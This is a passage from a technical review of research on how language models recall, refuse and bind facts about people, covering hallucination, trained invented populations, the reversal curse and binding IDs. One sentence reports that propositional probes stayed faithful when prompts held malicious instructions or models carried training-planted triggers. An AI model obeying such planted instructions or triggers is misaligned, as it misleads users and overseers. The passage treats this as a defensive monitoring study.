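The Karpathy example suggests that a model hallucinates when it recognizes a person but doesn't know the requested fact. By extension, famous names should attract wrong answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that roughly fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

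The researchers measured fame by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. In 61% of the questions, the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. All eight model settings did better on these questions than on the others, though they should have done worse if fame made models more likely to choose a wrong candidate.

| Model setting | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors otherwise |
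|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

One likely reason is that models contain more information about famous scientists, which makes those scientists easier to rule out. Models also made fewer errors when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%.

Many errors occurred even though the model could recall the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the decisive fact for each candidate. In the low-thinking setting, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the error rate was zero in six of the eight settings and at most 3.4% in the other two.

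Hu and colleagues suspect that specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award, override the decisive fact, but they can't confirm this because they had access only to the models' answers. The results are evidence against a general bias towards famous names. They don't test whether familiarity with Karpathy can suppress a refusal, because the questions made the model choose between two names and gave it no option to decline.

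Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to refuse more directly. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others lacked a necessary piece of text. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared the scores of two possible first tokens:

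$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The first term is the logit of the most likely token that would begin an answer, and the second is the logit of the most likely token that would begin a refusal such as "I don't know". The model leans towards answering if Δ is positive. On one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 for Qwen 3.5 4B, so the most likely answer token was about $e^{3.25} \approx 26$ times as likely as the most likely refusal token.

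On average, Δ was lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that an answer was missing, but Δ was still positive or zero for 27% of these questions. The researchers traced the decision to a small share of each model's attention heads and MLP layers, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering tend to come earlier than those that favour abstaining, which often fail to reverse the decision.

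To test this, Nguyen and colleagues amplified each group of components. Moderately amplifying those that promote abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers. Amplifying the components that promote answering tenfold eliminated nearly all unnecessary refusals.

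Unexpectedly, ablating the components that favour answering made the models switch from refusing to answering more often than the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

This account seems to reverse the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and familiarity suppresses it, but the two accounts concern different models and different kinds of questions. A question about Einstein that nobody can answer still contains a familiar name, so a known-entity feature would give the wrong signal even when working normally. The commit-abstain experiments did not vary whether the model knew the person in the question.

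Some evidence suggests that both stages exist in one model. In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka found a separate refusal direction 14 layers after the familiarity direction. Steering against it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering towards it did not make the model refuse questions about well-known ones. The two directions were nearly orthogonal. Misplaced familiarity is therefore a plausible cause of errors like the false Karpathy paper, but a model can also detect that it lacks an answer and still give one.

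### Is this self-knowledge?

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the known-name and unknown-name features may be a form of self-knowledge, because they indicate what the model can recall. They add that this self-knowledge may cover only the model's ability to recall facts.

They labelled entities by whether the model answered questions about them correctly, and the features separate the two groups, which supports their interpretation. But a model that has seen a name in thousands of documents will tend both to recognize it and to recall facts about the person, so the features could simply measure how often the name, or something very like it, appeared in training. The higher correlations after Polish training fit this explanation equally well.

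The Bielik results favour the more modest interpretation. The signal for Lewandowski is near its maximum even though the model can't reliably describe him, so the signal indicates at most that he exists, not how much the model knows about him.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features affect a model's answers about its own knowledge, by asking Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure that it knew a particular entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Boosting the known-name feature pushed it further towards "yes", and boosting the unknown-name feature had the opposite effect on known entities, but the influence was slight. The features strongly control refusals but apparently have much less effect on these answers.

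Another feature comes closer to indicating whether the model can answer a particular question. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, its activation just before the answer was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 73% of the time. The test left out basketball players because the model refused almost all questions about them, so it is unclear how well the feature works for people. The feature is also active on news reports about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire, so it may represent missing information in general.

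A better test would separate how often a model saw a name in training from how much it could learn about the person. Some names would appear often with hardly any facts attached, and others would appear rarely but with complete biographies. If the known-name feature were more active for the frequent names, it would measure familiarity. More activity for the names with biographies would strengthen the case for self-knowledge. Researchers can arrange this more easily with invented people than with real ones.

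## Models trained on invented populations

When a model trained on the web correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have seen the same question in its training data. To rule out the second explanation, some researchers train models on biographies of people who don't exist. They decide which facts each person has, and how often and in what words the model sees them. They draw most facts independently, so that a person's birthplace doesn't help predict their employer. A model that names people's employers correctly much more often than chance must have learned something about those individuals.

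### A population of 100,000

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created the dataset on which most of this work builds. It contains 100,000 people with unique full names. A program writes their biographies by filling in sentence templates, of which there are about 50 for each attribute. A biography assembled from these templates might read:

> Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. She originated from Princeton, NJ. She graduated from Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She dedicated her studies to Communications. She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. She gained work experience in Menlo Park, CA.

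| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 |
| Birth city | 200 |
| University | 300 |
| Major | 100 |
| Employer | 263 |
| Work city | Fixed by the employer |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2-style models on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. Fine-tuning teaches a model what the questions look like, but the answers about the other half have to come from the biographies.

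### Stored but out of reach

A model that had seen one fixed biography per person could recite the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came right after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, still failed on the questions. Varying the text of the biographies greatly improved accuracy.

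| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, reordered but with the same wording | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict a person's attributes from the model's activations at different points in the biography. In the model trained on one fixed text, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to chance, until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding text, as if it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta. In the model trained on five varied texts, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the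 biography mentioned any of them.

A second set of probes used only the person's name as input, and their accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions. These probes also made small changes to the model's input embeddings, so they did more than read the model, but they made the same kind of change in every model. Both models store Anya's employer, but her name leads to it only in the second. A network can therefore store a fact about someone without linking it to that person.

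How a model stores one person's facts also depends on the other people in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to associate facts with names, and then done the same for everyone else. This is generic person knowledge, but it differs from knowing which jobs are common.

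Large commercial models also store facts they fail to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading models encoded nearly all the facts in its benchmark but often failed to recall them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled a substantial fraction of the facts they had otherwise missed.

### Mixing questions with biographies

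In two-stage training, the model learns the biographies first and is then fine-tuned on questions. In mixed training, it sees both from the start. With one fixed biography per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's model reached 86.6% accuracy after mixed training and 9.7% after two-stage training on people whose questions it had never seen.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in versions of Llama, Pythia and Qwen with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers took models already trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on data about 10,000 invented people. Accuracy on questions about the held-out people was more than 38 percentage points higher with mixed training, although models trained by either method stored the biographies successfully.

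The researchers compared a model's activations just before it produced an attribute in a biography with those just before it answered a question about the same attribute. For one attribute, the activations were similar enough for successful recall for 76% of people after mixed training, but only 20% after two-stage training. The researchers chose the directions for this comparison partly to bring out differences in failed cases, so the clear threshold between success and failure is less surprising than it looks.

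Probing the two-stage model provides better evidence. A probe could recover most facts from the model's activations on biographies, but few from its activations on questions. The model had stored the facts, but a question didn't put it in a state from which it could retrieve them. Zhang and colleagues explain that mixed training adjusts the weights for both formats at once, which favours a single representation that works for both. In two-stage training, nothing makes the second representation match the first.

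### From a fact back to a person

Even the best models in these experiments could rarely name a person from facts about them. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave models all of a person's attributes and asked for only the first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even with mixed training and varied biographies. It improved only when the training texts put some attributes before the name.

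Berglund, Tong and colleagues found the same problem independently and named it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
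|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The model had apparently learned nothing about the reverse fact, not even weakly. However, a model can easily reverse a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores the fact.

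Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 identified a parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent, it identified the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the second figure, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap. The likely reason is that many more web pages mention Tom Cruise and then name his mother than the reverse.

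*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that natural-language sentences are rarely reversible. It points out that "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different with the two illnesses swapped. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise argues that a fair test needs a valid inverse relation, not just the same words in a different order. "Mother of" has a valid inverse, so the objection doesn't explain the failure with Tom Cruise.

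One remedy is to train on reversed text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) tried this on the 100,000 biographies. Models could then find some full names, provided the reversal kept each name intact, but accuracy stayed near zero when the only clue was a birth date. Shared birthdays can't fully explain the low accuracy. There are 67,200 possible dates, so each belongs to about 1.5 people on average, and a model that had learned every birth date would still be right about half the time.

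Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers fail to reverse facts partly because they represent a person differently as the subject of a fact than as its answer. They replaced each person's tokenized name with a single unique vector and used it in both roles. Ordinary transformers could then learn to reverse facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first.

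Wang and Sun's second explanation concerns people with similar names. Suppose that the names of persons *a* and *b* activate the neurons of an MLP layer with strengths α and β. A training step on both people then changes the model's representation of *a* by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where *L* is the loss and η the size of the step. The first term is the change that *a* needs, and the second is a change meant for *b*. If each name activates ten neurons at strength 1 and the two names share four of them, the second term has a weight of 4, compared with 10 for the first. Learning about one Anya therefore disturbs what the model has learned about another. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts a person's internal representation instead of the next word. It could reverse facts about people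 with two-token names, but it did worse as more people shared each first name and surname.

Training a model to answer reversed questions doesn't necessarily give it one unified fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, including names. With this method, Google's BERT correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45.0%. Both scored zero when the training never hid the name they later had to produce.

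The team then compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse, and found that they were far apart. A linear probe could not find a distinctive step between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry, but can't rule out a more complicated link. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reaches a compatible result mathematically. Under its assumptions, the two directions occupy different blocks of a weight matrix, and training on one direction leaves the other's block at zero.

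This complicates the separate-store hypothesis. A model may store one entry that leads from Daphne Barrington's name to her film and another that leads from the film to her name. A search at her name would find only the first.

### How many people fit in a model?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much biographical information a model can hold. They counted it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Choosing among *n* equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits. The work city adds nothing, because the employer determines it, but each person also has one of two possible pronoun options in the calculation. One person therefore takes

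$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The birth date alone accounts for 16 of these bits.

The researchers estimated from each model's loss how many bits it must have stored. When a model saw every fact 1,000 times during training, the best models of each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A model with one billion parameters could then hold

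$$\frac{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{47.6} \approx 42 \text{ million people}$$

The model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to real members of the population. This adds about 2 bits per person and lowers the total to roughly 40 million. The 40 million figure is an extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had about half a billion parameters.

Capacity also depends heavily on the training data. With 100 exposures per fact, it fell to about 1 bit per parameter, or about 20 million people. When seven eighths of the training text was useless for the task, capacity at 100 exposures fell by another factor of 20, to about one million people. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of two. A web-trained model has to learn much besides biographies, so it would hold far fewer people than the ideal figure suggests.

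The capacity result also limits how many people can have a neuron of their own. At 40 million people, the model has about 25 parameters per person, while a single MLP neuron in the smallest GPT-2 has 1,536 weights. A model close to its capacity can't give everyone a dedicated neuron, so people have to share neurons. A model with room to spare could still dedicate neurons to a few people. After 1,000 exposures, models without MLP layers stored almost as much per parameter as models with them, so attention layers can hold biographical facts too.

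### Statistics first, individuals later

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about generic and person-specific knowledge. They measured an eight-layer transformer's knowledge throughout its training on invented biographies. They tested each person with sentence templates that had not appeared with that person in training, so memorized sentences wouldn't help.

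To separate the two kinds of knowledge, they calculated how well a model could do if it knew everything about the population but nothing about any individual. They call this the "no knowledge" baseline, although such a model has complete generic knowledge. Its loss is the entropy of the attribute's distribution, which in bits is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where *p(v)* is the share of people with value *v*. Suppose that half the population lives in Cairo, a quarter in Shanghai and a quarter in Rotterdam. The best strategy for a stranger is to give these cities probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, for an average loss of 1.5 bits. A model with a lower loss must know something about where particular people live.

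Learning had three phases. In the first, which was brief, the model learned the overall distribution of each attribute and reached the baseline. In the second, its performance stayed there, sometimes for a long time. In the third, it began to learn which values belonged to which people. The same pattern appeared with different model sizes, learning rates and population sizes, and even in a network that used recurrence instead of attention.

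The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. One possible reason is that a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the person's attributes stay the same, and in a larger population each person comes up less often. Zucchet and colleagues also found that during the plateau the model was developing the attention patterns that connect an attribute to the person's name. These patterns are part of the same recall circuit that researchers have found in large models.

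They tested the importance of these patterns with a form of activation patching. They saved one model's attention patterns at various points in its training, then trained a new model from scratch that had to use the saved patterns instead of its own. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. It still had to learn every individual, but it could start right away. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attends mainly to words such as "lives in", which are enough to predict the distribution of cities, and only a little to the name. As a result, errors in predicting the city do little to change how the model processes the name.

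The experiment suggests that there are two kinds of generic knowledge: statistics about people and a method for looking up anyone by name. The model learns both before it learns much about anyone in particular.

This also helps explain why celebrities improved recall of other people. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others, the plateau became shorter, presumably because the model could develop its lookup method on the frequent people. But the model then took longer to learn the rarer ones. Training first on a small group and later on everyone combined the advantages of uneven and even exposure, and the model ended up with more knowledge.

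### Strangers and newcomers

Once the model began to learn individuals, its predictions about people outside the training data got worse. During the plateau, it would have given the correct odds of each city for a stranger. Afterwards, it confidently predicted wrong values for strangers, though less confidently than for people it had seen. The population's statistics had not changed, but learning about individuals had interfered with the model's use of them. The lower confidence could signal that a name is unfamiliar, like the signal Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, but this model had not been trained to decline to answer.

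Zucchet and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned a trained model only on new individuals, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people caused more damage. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so further training alone didn't explain the collapse.

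The attention patterns barely changed during this process, so the network apparently lost the facts but kept its method for looking them up. A small network with one hidden layer and no attention showed the same kind of forgetting on a toy task, which suggests that the damage occurs in the MLP layers. The overlap between similar names that Wang and Sun describe could be one cause, but Zucchet and colleagues didn't test this.

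In this model, person-specific knowledge could change drastically while at least part of the generic knowledge stayed intact. But the facts about one person were not well protected from changes to the facts about another. Neither storage hypothesis fits this neatly, because the lookup method is separate from the facts but the facts about different people share the same weights. The experiments added whole groups of people, so they don't show how much damage a targeted change to one person's facts would do.

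### How far invented people resemble real ones

The invented populations lack most of the correlations between facts about real people. Allen-Zhu and Li drew birth years from 1900 to 2099, so someone in their dataset may work for a company founded long after their death. Real employers tend to hire people with relevant degrees, and many people live near where they grew up. Such correlations reduce the number of bits needed to describe each person. If a university offered only 10 of the 100 majors, knowing the university would reduce the information needed to specify the major from 6.6 bits to 3.3. The same model could then store more people, but part of its apparent knowledge of individuals would be generic knowledge.

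Because a person's employer determines their work city, models tended to link the city to the company instead of the person, and the city was the hardest attribute to extract by name. Presenting attributes in a fixed order can have a similar effect even when they are independent. In one version of the dataset, the university always came before the major, and probes predicted the major much better after the biography had mentioned the university.

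Newer datasets include some of these connections. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) groups 2,000 invented people into two-person households whose members share an address and a move-in year. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds spouses, siblings, parents and children. A marriage is a fact about two people, so removing everything about one spouse would also remove something about the other.

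Real people also differ greatly in how often they appear in training data. Many experiments show the model every fact 100 or 1,000 times, whereas a private individual may appear on only a few web pages. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a more recent part of the series, acknowledges that uneven frequencies might be more realistic but still uses equal exposure, because results with uneven frequencies can depend heavily on how the texts about the rarest people happen to be formatted.

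Finally, an invented name reveals nothing about its owner. Someone who has never heard of the sprinter Pietro Mennea could still guess from his name that he was Italian. A "no knowledge" baseline for real people would have to account for what a name suggests about nationality, sex and generation, which is much harder to calculate than the share of an invented population living in Cairo.

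## Keeping apart people who are introduced in the prompt

Given the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok.", a language model can answer where Bob lives. Its weights store facts about Michael Jordan but nothing about this Bob, so the answer has to come from the prompt. The model must connect each person to the right city, which researchers call binding.

### Matching tags

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied binding mainly in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model has to get Thailand from the prompt and Bangkok from its weights.

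One proposal is that the model gives each person and their country a shared tag, or binding ID. If the prompt places Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, Alice and France both carry tag 0, while Bob and Thailand carry tag 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. The tag indicates only that Bob and Thailand belong together.

This account leads to two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that the vectors at each name or country contain only that item and its tag. If researchers replace the vectors at "France" with those at "Peru" from another prompt, where Peru was also in the first pair, the model should answer that Alice lives in Lima and that Bob still lives in Bangkok. The results matched this prediction. When the researchers replaced the vectors for both the name and the country in the first pair, the model linked the new name to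 the new country and showed almost no preference about where the original person lived.

The second prediction, position independence, is that if the model matches tags, it shouldn't matter where in the text the tagged items are. These models handle a token's position separately from its content, so the researchers could make Alice's vectors appear to be in Bob's place and Bob's in Alice's. If position alone linked people to countries, the answers would have switched, but they barely changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

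### Swapping two people's tags

Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model attaches tags by simple addition. If *f* is the vector for a name, *g* the vector for a country, and *b* and *c* are the forms the tag takes on names and countries, then

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_1, \qquad Z_{\text{Thailand}} = g(\text{Thailand}) + c_1$$

and likewise for Alice and France with tag 0. To estimate the difference between the two country tags, $\delta = c_1 - c_0$, the researchers subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged over 500 samples, so that the countries' own contributions roughly cancelled out. They could then swap the tags:

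$$g(\text{France}) + c_0 + \delta = g(\text{France}) + c_1$$

$$g(\text{Thailand}) + c_1 - \delta = g(\text{Thailand}) + c_0$$

France now has Bob's tag, so the model should put Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the tags on the names should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the prompt.

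| Intervention | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the tags on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

A confused model would be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means that it consistently gave the other person's city.

The researchers could also make new tags by combining existing ones, and these usually worked if they were far enough apart. When two people's tags were nearly the same, accuracy fell to about 50%.

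Information about a person is therefore much easier to change without affecting other people when it comes from the prompt than when it is stored in the weights. For example, replacing Alice's country doesn't change Bob's. The vector for a country doesn't depend on who lives there, so France is linked to Alice only by the tag they share.

### Boxes have tags too

The tags aren't specific to people. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from prompts about three people and their countries, then added tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 33% for guessing. Tags from a task with attributes several tokens long reached only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are widespread but not universal.

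Networks can develop tags without learning anything about people. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens with the same structure as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Swapping the tags changed the answer as expected in 100% of cases, even in a network without attention.

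The variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the swap worked in 23% of cases. It worked in 44% when each token was always a name or always an attribute during training. Ordinary text resembles this second condition in that "Alice" is rarely an attribute, but it is otherwise far more varied.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the order in which the text introduces things determines the binding. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes, and analysed the model's vectors for the boxes. In the middle layers, they found a direction along which the boxes were arranged in order of mention.

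Moving a box's vector along this direction changed the model's answer about what the box contained. In one prompt, the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. Moving Box Z's vector by one step made the model answer that Box Z contained the stone, and moving it by two steps changed the answer to the map. A third step still gave the map, because each place in the order covers a range of values. Similar interventions worked on prompts about people, such as one in which Alex sells beans and John sells pie.

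This need not conflict with position independence, because order of mention differs from token position. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of a prompt moves all the boxes to later positions without changing their order. Feng and Steinhardt also changed the positions of vectors after the model had computed them, when the order could already be part of the tag.

A person in a story usually has more than one attribute. A follow-up paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. From the vector at "Berlin", the researchers could read two numbers, one indicating the second person and the other the second kind of fact. Plotted on two axes, the facts formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and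 kinds of fact along the other.

In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, shifting the person number in the question made the model favour the next person's fact. Disturbing these directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random ones had little or no effect. The grid reflects meaning as well as order. Kinds of fact with similar meanings were close together, while jobs that Bob has, for instance, were separate from jobs that he hates. The texts were synthetic, and the study doesn't explain how the model builds the grid.

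### Finding one person in a long list

A model might manage two or three people by order alone, but longer lists are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two binding tasks on all nine models and all ten tasks on two of them. They found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer:

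- The positional mechanism uses the person's place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as the person's name, to find whatever the text links to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

Normally all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers used pairs of prompts designed to make the three lead to different answers. This example extends one of theirs to five people.

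| Place | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| 5 | Sue loves soup | Sue loves soup |
| Question | What does Sue love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers would copy the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. Ann is second in the second prompt, so if the vector encodes her position, the model should answer "jam", the second food in the first prompt. If it encodes her name, the model should answer "ale". If it points to the answer, the model should answer "pie", Pete's food in the first prompt. If the vector has no effect, the model should still answer "soup".

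In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, as if the position signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and compensated for this imprecision.

Models need the reflexive mechanism because information flows only forward through the text. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include Tim's name, so a model asked "What does Tim love?" can use the name to find "tea". But the vector at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later, so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and follows it back. Accordingly, models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and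 more on the lexical one when it came last.

The copied vector contained a pointer to the answer at first, and the answer itself only at a later layer. The researchers tested this with an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the first prompt. Copying the vector did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it from one layer later did.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarize the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer at place *i*:

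$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid p, \sigma_p^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i = l] + w_{\text{ref}}[i = r]$$

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places the three mechanisms point to, and the weights *w* set each mechanism's strength. A bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve that is widest for people in the middle. The formula scored 0.95 for agreement with Gemma 2 2B's answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all places as equally likely. A blurred position without the other two mechanisms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the gap comes from assuming that the position is exact.

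### More people, more confusion?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20. The positional mechanism worked at both ends of the list at every length, but weakened in the middle as the list grew. A probe also distinguished the middle positions less accurately in longer lists.

A weaker positional signal doesn't necessarily cause errors. In an ordinary prompt the mechanisms point to the same answer, but the experiments made them point to different ones. When the researchers made the positional mechanism match either of the others, the model consistently answered correctly.

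They also tested what happens when the other mechanisms fail, by copying in a vector that referred to a name or food missing from the prompt. The model then relied on position, and its answers were scattered around the correct position. So when a model confuses people in a long list, it may tend to give the attributes of someone mentioned near the right person.

Long passages between people may make this worse. When the researchers inserted filler sentences with no people or objects to keep track of, the mechanisms stayed stable at first. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker and the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

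### Reading the links directly

If a model uses tags to link people to their attributes, researchers can read those links without asking the model anything. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) did this with Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2. Each text in the study describes two people and gives the country, occupation and favourite food of each.

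A propositional probe works in two steps. First, simple probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. Then, for each attribute, the method chooses the name with the most similar tag, using

$$d(s,t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the vectors at the two tokens, *U* contains the directions that carry the tags, and *S* gives each direction's importance. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should extract that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist.

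To find the directions in *U*, the researchers moved both people's tags to their midpoint, so the model could only guess between the two answers. They then calculated which small changes to a name and an attribute together would make the right answer more likely again.

The team trained the probes only on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The score was the number of correct extracted facts divided by the number of distinct facts that were extracted, true, or both. If there were six true facts and the probes extracted five of them plus one wrong one, the score would be 5/7, or 0.71. The probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly. But they need fixed lists of possible names and attributes, so they can't discover an unexpected kind of fact.

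The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong. In tests with malicious instructions in the prompt, hidden triggers planted during training, and gender bias, the extracted facts were more faithful to the text than the model's answers.

The gender test uses texts whose facts about a person may contradict what a model has learned about people in general. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female. The CEO must therefore be a woman, but a model may still answer according to the stereotype. The probe results suggest that the stereotype affects the answer more than the link between the CEO and "female" does. The grid method of Dai, Heinzerling and Inui identified the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it contradicted it.

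### Contradicting stored facts about a real person

A prompt can also contradict the facts about a person stored in a model's weights. Suppose the prompt states that Michael Jordan plays tennis and then asks for his sport. Binding him to the sport given in the prompt leads to "tennis", while looking up his sport in the weights leads to "basketball".

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on such conflicts, including 532 prompts that gave an athlete the wrong sport. On average, the models gave the stored answer only 22% of the time, though larger models did so more often. The last column shows how closely the ranking of models by this rate matched their ranking by size, with 1 being a perfect match.

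| Fact in the prompt | Stored answer given | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | 0.81 |
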